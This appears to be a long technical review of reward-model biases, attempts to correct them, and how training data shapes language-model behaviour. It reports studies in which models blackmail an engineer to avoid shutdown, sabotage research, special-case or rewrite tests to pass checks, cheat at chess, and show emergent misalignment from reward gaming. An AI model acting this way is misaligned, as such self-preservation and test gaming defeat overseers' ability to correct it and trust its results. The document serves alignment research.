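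The order of options in a question also affected the scores. When Fein and colleagues listed possible answers in a sentence, accuracy on maths problems differed depending on whether the right answer came first or last, by 24 points for Skywork-Llama-8B and 37 for DeBERTa. The newer models mostly favoured the first position, while DeBERTa favoured the last. The order should not matter to someone who knows the right answer, so this looks like an added bias, although the training data might contain a similar pattern. The effect was generally larger in maths than in other subjects, as expected if models rely more on position when they cannot check the answer.

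Finally, Fein and colleagues looked for a preference for the style of particular language models. For each of ten language models, they calculated the probability it assigned to a response relative to the other nine, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. This evidence is weaker than the rest because nobody changed the style of a given response, and some language models may write better answers. To show that the reward model had added a bias, one would also have to measure how much the labels themselves favor each style.

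### Correcting a bias inside the model

Fein and colleagues tried to remove these biases without retraining. A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, h, from which its last layer computes the score. For hedging, they averaged h over hedged answers and over plain ones, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents hedging. They then removed the part of h that lies along it:

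h′ = h − α(p·h)p

With α = 1, the corrected h′ has no component left in that direction.

The effect on the score is easy to work out if the last layer is linear, so that the score is w·h for some weights w. The corrected score is

w·h′ = w·h − α(p·h)(w·p)

which is the same as replacing the weights w with w − α(w·p)p. If training had already found the weights with the lowest loss, no such replacement can fit the training labels better. The correction therefore overrides an association in the labels that someone has judged undesirable. It does not repair a failure to fit them.

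The correction worked well for length and hedging. As the table of maths results shows, AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on long correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while its accuracy on concise ones hardly changed. The penalty for hedging a correct answer fell from an average of 22.6 points to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, depending on the model. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly after the length correction, from 70.1% to 69.3%, and did not change after the hedging correction. When the models were used to choose the best of 64 solutions to new maths problems, the length correction raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

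For answer order, the correction reduced DeBERTa's large differences but left those of some newer models almost unchanged. Removing a direction can also discard useful information. Fein and colleagues tested whether models' preference for a label of high, medium or low confidence depended on whether the answer was correct. Full removal raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

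Agreement with the user was hard to correct. On maths questions, the correction made AllenAI-Llama-8B follow wrong suggestions more often, up from 76% to 89%. It also made correct suggestions help less often on questions the model had got wrong, down from 96% to 28%. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement overlaps with useful signals inside the model, and they expect style to be hard to correct with a linear method for a similar reason. They add that unwanted features in preference data are often correlated with quality and with one another, so suppressing one may only make a model rely on another.

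### Dialect

The same methods can test whether a reward model treats groups of users differently. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used rules to translate 1,843 pairs from the original RewardBench from mainstream English into African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They assumed that translation did not change which response was better. All 17 reward models were less accurate on the translated pairs. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

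Some of the errors concerned safety. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, one reward model gave a higher score to the response that refused. It preferred the response that supplied a number when the prompt was translated to "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and both responses were translated as well.

If the labels are still correct after translation, these errors come from the models, since both versions have the same labels. Mire and colleagues suggest that AAL is rare in preference data and that this partly explains the errors. The predictions about optimal reward models give little assurance here because they apply only to text like the training data. Errors on a rare dialect also add little to the total loss, much like errors on a small minority in the experiments by Bachoc and colleagues.

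Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the same response in the two varieties. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher on average, even when the prompt was in AAL. This preference could come from the labels, since earlier research found that annotators were more likely to mark AAL as offensive. The translation could also explain part of it, because people who rated the spelling rules gave the translated texts only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness.

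Tests on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts make that second possibility more plausible. Nine models favoured the AAL version, six favoured the mainstream one, and two showed no clear preference. But most of the texts were social media posts, and the models scored them without a prompt, which is not how developers normally use reward models.

It is also unclear what kind of reply a reward model should favour when a user writes in AAL. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Some of these users might therefore prefer a model that scores replies in AAL lower, but that would not justify a model that is less accurate at judging which reply is helpful or safe.

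## Removing one proxy and optimising what remains

Researchers choose the responses when they test a reward model, but during policy training the policy produces them, and training favours whatever raises the score. A correlation that was reliable in the preference data can then become unreliable.

In the earlier padding example, length was good evidence of correctness in the preference data, so P(correct | long) was high. But a policy can set the length itself, so the relevant probability during training is P(correct | do(long)), which may be no higher than for short answers.

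The usual formula for the optimal policy multiplies each response's old probability by exp(β × score). It follows that as β grows, the average of any feature changes at the rate

d E[feature] / dβ = Cov(feature, score)

where the average and the covariance are over the policy's current responses to a prompt. A feature therefore becomes more common whenever it is positively correlated with the score, even if the reward model gives it no weight. The covariance also changes during training, because the responses do.

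### Low error and high regret

Regret is the true reward that a policy loses compared with the best available policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that limiting a reward model's expected error does not in general guarantee low regret, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026). The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model does not fully solve the problem, because the optimised policy may still concentrate on responses that the starting model rarely produces.

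For example, suppose that ordinary responses are worth between 0 and 1 and the reward model scores them perfectly, but one response in a thousand is worth 0 and scores 1.01. The average error is only about 0.001, yet a policy that maximises the score always gives a worthless response, so its regret is 1, the largest possible.

A low enough error guarantees low regret if the test data cover every response. Let ε be the average absolute error and p the probability of the rarest response in the test data. A policy that maximises the score has a regret of at most ε/p. A worse response can score highest only if the reward model's errors on it and on the best response add up to at least the difference in their true rewards. The average weights each error by the response's probability, which is at least p. With p = 0.001, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.0001. A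 language model can produce so many texts that p is practically zero, which makes the guarantee worthless.

The penalty for drift helps only if the errors are not too large. At β = 1, a lead of 10 points multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000, raising its probability from 0.1% to 96%.

The maths experiments by Yang and colleagues include a real case of this mismatch. A standard reward model picked the better solution in 67.9% of new pairs, and another reward model, InfoRM, did so in 66.1%. The starting policy solved 66.9% of the problems. Training it on the standard model raised this to 67.8%, but training it on InfoRM lowered it to 48.0%.

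### Gaming and improvement

People also adapt to the rules that score them. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) describes a hypothetical company that screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who realise this may contribute more. Doing so makes them better engineers if contributing builds skill, but only raises their scores if skill merely leads people to contribute. The company's records of past applicants could fit either explanation.

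In the model that Miller and colleagues use, an applicant with features x chooses the change a that maximises f(x + a) − c(a; x), where f is the score and c is the cost of the change. The change is an intervention on the features. The improvement that a rule produces is

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

The rule encourages improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming otherwise. For a language model, one can think of the policy as the applicant and the penalty for drift as the cost.

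Rewarding a feature can improve the outcome even if the feature has no effect on it. In one example, X influences the outcome Y, and Y influences Z, but the rule rewards only Z. If changing X and Z together is easier than changing Z alone, people raise both, and Y improves. Similarly, rewarding length could make a policy more careful if careful work were the easiest way to write a longer answer, but the policy will pad its answers if padding is easier.

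Miller and colleagues prove that a designer who could always find rules that produce improvement could also work out the direction of cause and effect. Suppose we know that V and W are directly connected, but not which one influences the other. We ask the designer for a rule that improves W when people can change only V. Such a rule exists if V influences W, but if W influences V, changing V cannot improve W and the designer must report failure. Asking this once for each connection gives the direction of every arrow in the causal graph. The proof assumes that whenever V influences W, some way of changing V would raise the average of W.

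Observational data generally cannot determine these directions, so a designer needs causal knowledge from another source to succeed. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes some later methods that obtain this knowledge through indirect experiments or by using published scoring rules as instrumental variables, a standard technique for estimating causal effects. Those methods work only for regression.

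### Adding causal assumptions to reward models

Developers of reward models can supply the missing knowledge as assumptions. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this by adding artificial pairs to the preference data. Their method, Crome, has four steps:

1. A language model lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
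2. It rewrites answers to make one of these attributes better or worse, changing as little else as possible. The better version becomes the preferred response.
3. The developers place pairs of answers under an unrelated question and label them as ties.
4. They keep the artificial pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure, and train a new reward model on these together with the original data.

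The ties are meant to train the reward model to ignore superficial differences. If making an answer less clear also makes it shorter, the rewritten pair could train the model to favour length. When the same two answers are paired with an unrelated question, neither is useful, however clear it is. Labelling them a tie trains the model to score them equally, which discourages a general preference for length.

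Crome requires a complete list of the good attributes, but it does not require a list of the spurious ones or edit them directly. Srivastava and colleagues assume that the true reward depends only on the question and the good attributes, and that this relationship would be the same with other annotators or writers. If the language model leaves something people care about off the list, Crome treats that attribute as spurious. Some of the tie labels are also questionable, because instructions for making a weapon and a refusal do not become equally acceptable when they are placed under an unrelated question.

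On RewardBench, Crome improved average accuracy by up to 5.4%, with gains of 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. It also outperformed the baselines when Srivastava and colleagues used it to select the best of N responses, across a range of N. This result is more relevant to policy training, because selecting from many responses is a mild form of optimisation.

Yang and colleagues change the reward model itself. Their method, CausalRM, starts from the list of numbers h that a language model computes from the text:

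- An encoder turns h into two lists, one for causal factors and one for non-causal factors.
- The final layer computes the score from the causal list alone, and a penalty limits how much information that list can hold.
- A decoder learns to reconstruct h from both lists, which discourages the encoder from discarding information.
- An additional network, the adversary, learns to predict people's choices from the non-causal list, while the encoder learns to make it fail.

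CausalRM was right on 70.1% of new maths pairs, compared with 67.9% for the standard model, and on 85.6% of pairs from other maths datasets, compared with 83.0%. The policy trained on it solved 74.0% of the problems, against 67.8%.

Yang and colleagues also tested a spurious cue in dialogue data. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones, then tested the models on pairs where the phrase was equally common in both. Compared with training on unaltered data, the standard model lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy and CausalRM lost 1.7.

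However, nothing in the training procedure identifies which features are causal. If length helps to predict people's choices, the adversary pushes it out of the non-causal list, and the encoder can then keep it only in the list that determines the score. Because that list can hold only limited information, training favours dropping the features that predict choices least well. In effect, CausalRM relies on unwanted features being weaker predictors than wanted ones.

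The added phrase was a strong predictor of which response was preferred. If it was added to the two responses in a pair independently, exactly one response had the phrase in 68% of the training pairs, and that response was preferred 94% of the time. An optimal predictor would have relied heavily on the phrase. The training objective therefore does not explain why CausalRM mostly ignored it, and the result is limited evidence that CausalRM would ignore other cues.

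### Removing one feature at a time

Many corrections target a single named feature. Examples include the probe correction by Fein and colleagues and the length penalties that some developers subtract from the score. When a policy optimises the corrected score and no longer gains from that feature, it may exploit a correlated one instead, much as a fairness constraint can move an effect from one path to another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

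Let φ₁, …, φ_K be measurable features of a response, such as length, stated confidence and flattery, and let Φ be the vector of all K features. The linear reliance of a reward model r on these features is

g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[Φr]

Both averages are over the audit distribution, the fixed set of prompts and responses on which people test the reward model. The entries of g are the weights that best reproduce the score as a weighted sum of the features, in the sense of least squares. To remove feature i, one subtracts its part of the sum:

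r′ = r − gᵢφᵢ

On the audit distribution, the corrected score r′ has no linear reliance on feature i and the same reliance as before on every other feature, so it is guaranteed to pass a check of feature i on the same data. But g depends on the responses as well as the reward model, so r′ may still rely linearly on feature i when it scores a trained policy's responses.

The choice of audit data can therefore change the correction. In one simulation, the score depended on a feature and its square. Lamparth and colleagues changed only the feature's average in the audit data, and its estimated weight moved from 1.0 to −1.4. The correction based on the first estimate lowered the policy's true reward, and the one based on the second raised it.

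To classify a correction, they compare a policy that optimises the original score with one that optimises the corrected score:

| True reward | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect on either measure | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

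### What an audit cannot distinguish

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can reliably distinguish success from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every response.

The proof uses one reward model, one correction, one audit distribution and four starting policies. Each response has three features, which we can think of as length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality, the reward model adds up all three features, and the correction removes length. In the starting policies' responses, the features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and confidence is uncorrelated with quality.

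At β = 1, optimisation raises the average of each feature by its covariance with the score. Removing length from the score therefore changes the averages by

change in confidence = −(correlation of length and confidence)

change in quality = −(correlation of length and quality)

The outcome depends on how the features are correlated in the starting policy's responses:

| Correlation of length and confidence | Correlation of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
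|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

An audit gives the same result in all four cases, because the starting policy has no influence on it.

The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence, whereas this table uses −0.5. With the published value, removing length lowers average confidence from 1.5 to 1.0. Lamparth and colleagues still count this drop as a sign of substitution, because their definition includes any change in another unwanted feature, even a reduction. This is a weakness in the definition, but the proof works with either sign.

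The theorem shows that an audit score cannot guarantee success for every starting policy, but an audit could still be a useful guide for a particular one. If the audit responses come from the starting policy, reweighting them by exp(β × score) gives an estimate of what the optimised policy will do. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the estimate is unreliable when the optimised policy favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

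Measures based on rankings also don't reflect the scale of the rewards. Halving every reward leaves the accuracy on pairs unchanged, but it affects training in the same way as doubling the penalty for drift. Subtracting a feature usually changes the spread of the rewards, so the policy may change for this reason alone.

### A length penalty in practice

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in a real language model by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with a reward model from Skywork. They subtracted λ points from the score for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in a response. They ran four random seeds for each λ value of 0, 4 and 8.

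| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

TriviaQA consists of general knowledge questions that the model answers in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and the measured rate of sycophancy did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

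Under the definitions above, this is harmful substitution. It is less clear that the policy became more confident because the reward model gave confident answers higher scores. Hedging adds words, so a length penalty discourages it directly. Shorter answers may also leave out reasoning that would have led to the right answer.

The penalty may have been too large. Lamparth and colleagues chose fixed values of λ instead of estimating how much this reward model favoured length, and Fein and colleagues had found that several Skywork models already penalised long maths solutions. One can test this by applying only a fraction of the penalty. If some fraction raises the true reward, the full penalty was too strong, but if none does, the penalised feature probably carried useful information.

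Length is also linked to flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage flattery, although it did not measurably do so in the training experiment.

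### Testing corrections on policies

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published corrections on five reward models by selecting the highest-scoring of several responses. One, by Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve to the relationship between score and length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, this reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

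That figure pools the responses to all prompts, but selection is among responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, all four newer reward models had a negative correlation after the correction, and for three of them it was further from zero than before. In one case, accuracy on school maths problems fell by 3.6 percentage points.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to establish a clean success. For five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these came from the surveyors' own tests. Another twelve reported better policies but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not measure the effect on a policy's true reward. None of the 30 measured the confidence of trained policies.

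The corrections may still have worked despite this lack of evidence. In the new tests, for example, the probe correction improved results with four of the five reward models.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising both the original and the corrected score, for example by selecting the best of N responses or briefly training a policy, and comparing the results. Developers should use at least two starting policies of different origins and judge correctness with a method independent of the reward model. They should report changes in correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, as well as the spread of the scores before and after the correction. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the change in true reward and the changes in the other unwanted features are enough to identify the outcome, but this follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes.

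Selection takes less work than policy training because both scores can rank the same responses. With 1,000 prompts, 64 responses to each and two starting policies, a developer would generate 128,000 responses and score each one twice. Policy training needs a separate run for each combination of score and starting policy, so at least four runs, or 16 with four seeds each. Measuring the true reward may take more work than either, since many tasks have no answer that a program can check and so need new human judgements. The test also covers only the features that someone has decided to measure.

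### Removing a path from the objective

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) change what the agent maximises instead of correcting the reward model. They call parts of the world "delicate" if an agent should not use them as a means to an end. For example, a system that recommends articles might get more clicks by changing its users' opinions. They propose training the agent to maximise only the part of its effect on the reward that does not pass through the delicate variable.

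Suppose, for example, that informative articles get 50 clicks per user and leave opinions unchanged. Inflammatory articles would get 45 if users' opinions stayed the same, but they make those opinions more extreme and so get 60. A system that maximises clicks therefore recommends the inflammatory articles.

A path-specific objective fixes users' opinions at the values they would have had under some baseline policy, which here are their present opinions. It keeps the direct path recommendation → clicks and removes recommendation → opinions → clicks. The inflammatory articles then count for only 45 clicks, so the system recommends the informative ones.

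To use this method, developers have to identify the delicate variable, know the causal paths through it and choose a baseline. They also have to estimate rewards in situations that never occur, such as the clicks that inflammatory articles would get if they had no effect on opinions. If the system can also increase clicks by making users anxious and the causal graph leaves out anxiety, the incentive to make them anxious remains.

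A system with no incentive to change users' opinions can still change them by accident. Suppose a third kind of article would get 51 clicks from users with their present opinions, but also makes those opinions more extreme. The path-specific objective would favour it over the informative articles. The method is therefore best suited to variables that a system is unlikely to change without an incentive.

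One could apply the same idea to a reward model by scoring each response as though it had the length that the starting policy would have given it. Padding would then not raise the score, but the reward model would need to assess content separately from length. Separating content from confidence is even harder, because changing how certain an answer sounds can also change what it claims.

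## When correct outcomes do not settle what is learned

The graphical theorems describe optimal predictors and assume that later cases resemble the training data. Two further problems can arise even when every outcome in the data is correct. Several rules may give the same outcomes in training but different ones later. Developers often grade only the end of a text but train a model on all of it, so the model also learns from parts nobody graded.

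### Rules that fit equally well

If every long answer in a preference dataset is correct and every short one is wrong, the data underspecify the rule, because a model can fit them by preferring either correct answers or long ones. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) found that models trained identically except for the random seed could be equally accurate on ordinary test data but perform differently on data chosen to stress them.

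In the best-known example with an AI agent, Langosco and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for reaching a coin in CoinRun, a simple platform game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles, so it had not lost its skill at the game. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

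The reward was correct in every training level, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going to the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. If the coin were elsewhere in a share q of the levels, always running to the end would lose at most a share q of the possible reward, and training would favour the coin only through that difference. In the original levels q was zero, so both rules were optimal. Theorems about what every optimal predictor does therefore cannot determine which rule is learned. That depends on the training method and on which rule is easier to learn.

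Developers face a similar problem when they train a language model on cases that resemble a safety test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one test, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In the other two, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time across the three tests.

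Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Training on these reduced the rate of misbehaviour on the test only to 15%. With better-written responses and almost three times as much text, the rate fell to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Such transcripts fit both a general rule of acting ethically and a narrow rule of behaving well in stories of this kind.

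A different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, worked better. Training on only 3 million tokens of it gave the same improvement as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better in the audits. One explanation is that the narrow rule no longer fits the data, since the assistant is not being tempted in these conversations. The quality of the advice also mattered. Before training, Claude rewrote each response to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

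Anthropic's released models show the same pattern, although they differ in many other ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the test-like dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations very different from those dilemmas, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

### Honest answers that taught gaming

Kutasov and colleagues also improved the test-like data without changing any outcome. When generating the responses, they used the system prompt, the text that precedes a conversation, to ask the model to be transparent and respect established rules, among other things. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant still resisted temptation in every transcript, but it discussed its ethical reasons more. After training on these transcripts, the model misbehaved about 3% of the time, compared with 15% after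 training on the originals. They repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

A 2025 experiment used the same method with a harmful prompt. Each coding problem came with test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that case as a special exception. The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if this required such exceptions, and it gamed the tests in 28% of its answers. They sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and checked them with a language model and by hand. This left 146 honest answers. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on these answers without the prompt that had encouraged gaming.

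The trained model gamed the tests on new problems from the same source more often than it had before training. Gaming fell when the researchers kept the encouraging prompt in the training data. The increase probably came from the reasoning that GPT-4o-mini wrote before each program. Half of these reasoning traces mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% noted that a test case was wrong. Most traces still looked innocent. The researchers found two clearly suspicious traces and one borderline case in a random sample of ten.

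The labels were perfect only in the sense that every answer in the training data had been judged honest. That judgment only determined which texts were included. A language model is trained to predict each next token, so its labels are all the tokens in those texts, including the reasoning.

Even so, a model that reproduced these texts perfectly would never game the tests, since every one of them ends in an honest program. The increase must therefore come from learning some parts of the texts more readily than others. Some made-up numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a model's reasoning focuses on the tests 10% of the time. It then games them in 60% of cases, and otherwise in 5%:

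0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 5% = 10.5%

Suppose training makes half of the reasoning focus on the tests, but also lowers the two rates of gaming to 35% and 2%:

0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 2% = 18.5%

Gaming becomes more common overall, even though it becomes rarer after each kind of reasoning. A model that already focused on the tests 80% of the time would game 49% of the time before training, so the same training would reduce its gaming.

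The results for other models fit this account. When the researchers trained them on GPT-4o-mini's answers without the encouraging prompt, GPT-4o gamed the tests more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates, gamed them less. But all of these models gamed the tests more than they did after ordinary training, which kept the prompt.

The experiment did not include training on the programs without the reasoning. If gaming still rose, the programs themselves would have to contain some trace of the prompt; otherwise, the reasoning would be responsible. The researchers agreed that this comparison would be very informative. They had tested only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they thought the effect was almost certainly not why today's leading models game tests.

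Readers disagreed about what the experiment shows. Some thought it supported the view that training strengthens the computations that led to a rewarded answer. Others objected that training changes a model in whatever way most easily makes the text more likely, which need not involve the computation that first produced it. Another reader found the result less surprising because developers already use a similar method to make a model behave as though a helpful prompt were always present. Another suggested that filtering favours problems where gaming is difficult and the most a model can do is talk about it. Sampling ten answers per problem makes this less likely, since it often yields an honest answer even where gaming is easy.

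The filter may also have missed some gamed answers. Checking by hand, the researchers found and removed two or three that the language model had overlooked. Such errors can matter, as Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) show in *Countdown-Code*. They trained models on about 15,600 solutions to arithmetic puzzles that had passed an automatic check, of which 1.2% passed by cheating, for example by rewriting the check. The models hardly cheated at first. During later reinforcement learning, which rewarded passing the check, several learned to cheat, and one did so in over 96% of its final answers. Since cheating was rare before that stage, a few missed examples seem unlikely to explain the 2025 result, which involved no reinforcement learning.

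### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Removing all suspicious reasoning might not be enough, because a model can pick up a trait from text that seems to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. A system prompt gives a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of cats.
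2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A "student" model trains on the remaining sequences without the system prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favourite. In the original experiments, this happened when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for instance, the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

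Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why a shared starting point matters. Suppose that the teacher differs from the base model by a small change d in its weights. The student starts from the base model and trains to match the teacher's outputs on some inputs, whatever they are. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs on those inputs with respect to the weights. To a close approximation, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by Jd. Under squared error, a small training step then changes the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

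dᵀ(JᵀJd) = |Jd|²

which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, even if the inputs have nothing to do with the trait.

A model with two weights shows how a student can acquire a teacher's trait without training on the input that reveals it. The model's output is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. The teacher's weights are θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0, and its trait is an output of 1 on the input (1, 0). The student's weights both start at 0, and it trains only on the input (1, 1), where the teacher's output is also 1. Gradient descent raises both weights equally until each is 0.5. The student's output on (1, 0) is then 0.5, half of the teacher's. A student with initial weights of −1 and 2 would already match the teacher on (1, 1), so training would not change its weights. The example also involves underspecification, since weights of 0 and 1 would match the teacher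 on (1, 1) without producing the trait.

The theorem covers only small steps and assumes the student is trained on the teacher's exact outputs. In the experiments, the student is usually trained only on sampled numbers and takes many steps. The theorem also does not rule out transfer between different base models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested for such transfer with small Pythia language models. They varied the initial weights and the order of the original training data, and compared each student with control students whose teachers had no special preference.

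| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal. Even in the last row, far more students beat every control than one would expect by chance. The effect therefore does not require a shared base model, but it is much stronger with one. These were small models, and the strongest transfer between different models often required so much training that the student's general language ability declined.

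Tang and colleagues also tested what carries the trait. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn to match how often each number came first in the teacher's answers. This preserved between 40% and 92% of the transfer in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in another family, OLMo. Part of the signal can therefore be a slight preference for certain numbers, which a filter for words about animals would not detect.

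Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues mostly trained students with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. Transfer grew and then shrank as they increased the number of added weights, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student gave wolves as its answer 50.4% of the time with the system prompt from its training and 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% before training. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA. But Tang and colleagues observed transfer in a Pythia model while training all of its weights, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

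A student can also acquire more serious traits than a fondness for animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a chess task that a model could win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the positions on the board. They altered a teacher's internal activations to make it cheat and had it generate number sequences. A student from the same base model, trained on the teacher's probabilities for these sequences, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games. The original model tried to cheat in 10.9%, and students of teachers without the tendency did so in at most 7.3%.

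Subliminal learning could explain part of the result in the experiment with honest programs, where GPT-4o-mini both wrote the answers and trained on them. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because other OpenAI models trained on the same answers also gamed the tests more when the prompt was left out of training than when it was kept. This evidence is not conclusive, because subliminal learning can sometimes occur between different models.

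### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

If removing a prompt can teach a model bad habits, adding one during training might prevent them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers to maths questions, written in capital letters. With ordinary training, the model learned both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

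Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the unwanted habit less surprising, so training changes the model less. The cross-entropy loss supports this idea, because its gradient with respect to the correct next token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 1% to 95%, the gradient shrinks from 0.99 to 0.05. The capital letters are still unexpected, so the model continues to learn them.

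This explanation implies that the wording of the instruction should matter, and it does. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) reports that prompts that more strongly elicited the unwanted behaviour before training were better at preventing it afterwards. Some of the experiments trained models on programs that gamed test cases, using prompts that explicitly asked for programs that would work only on those cases.

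The method has been most successful against emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other situations. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation cut the rate of emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less in three models. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, cite a reduction of 75% to 90% in Anthropic's own reinforcement learning, where gaming rewards had caused the misalignment. Anthropic has since used the method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026).

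The evidence on gaming itself is more mixed. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation reduced the learning of unwanted behaviour across their four settings, with little loss of the skills they wanted the models to learn. But in the coding tasks of *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculated models still gamed the reward in 23% to 45% of cases, depending on the evaluation's system prompt. Inoculation may also suppress a bad answer without teaching the model a good one. In *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, models inoculated against affirming users' false claims rarely gave the correct answer instead.

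In reinforcement learning the model writes its own training examples, so an instruction to misbehave can also lead it to try more bad strategies. Recontextualisation, which Azarbal and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids this by using different prompts for writing and for training. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them under a prompt that permits it. The experiment with honest programs changed the prompt in the opposite direction:

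| Method | Prompt while writing | Prompt while training | Effect on the unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest programs | Encourages gaming | Neutral | Rose in GPT-4o-mini |
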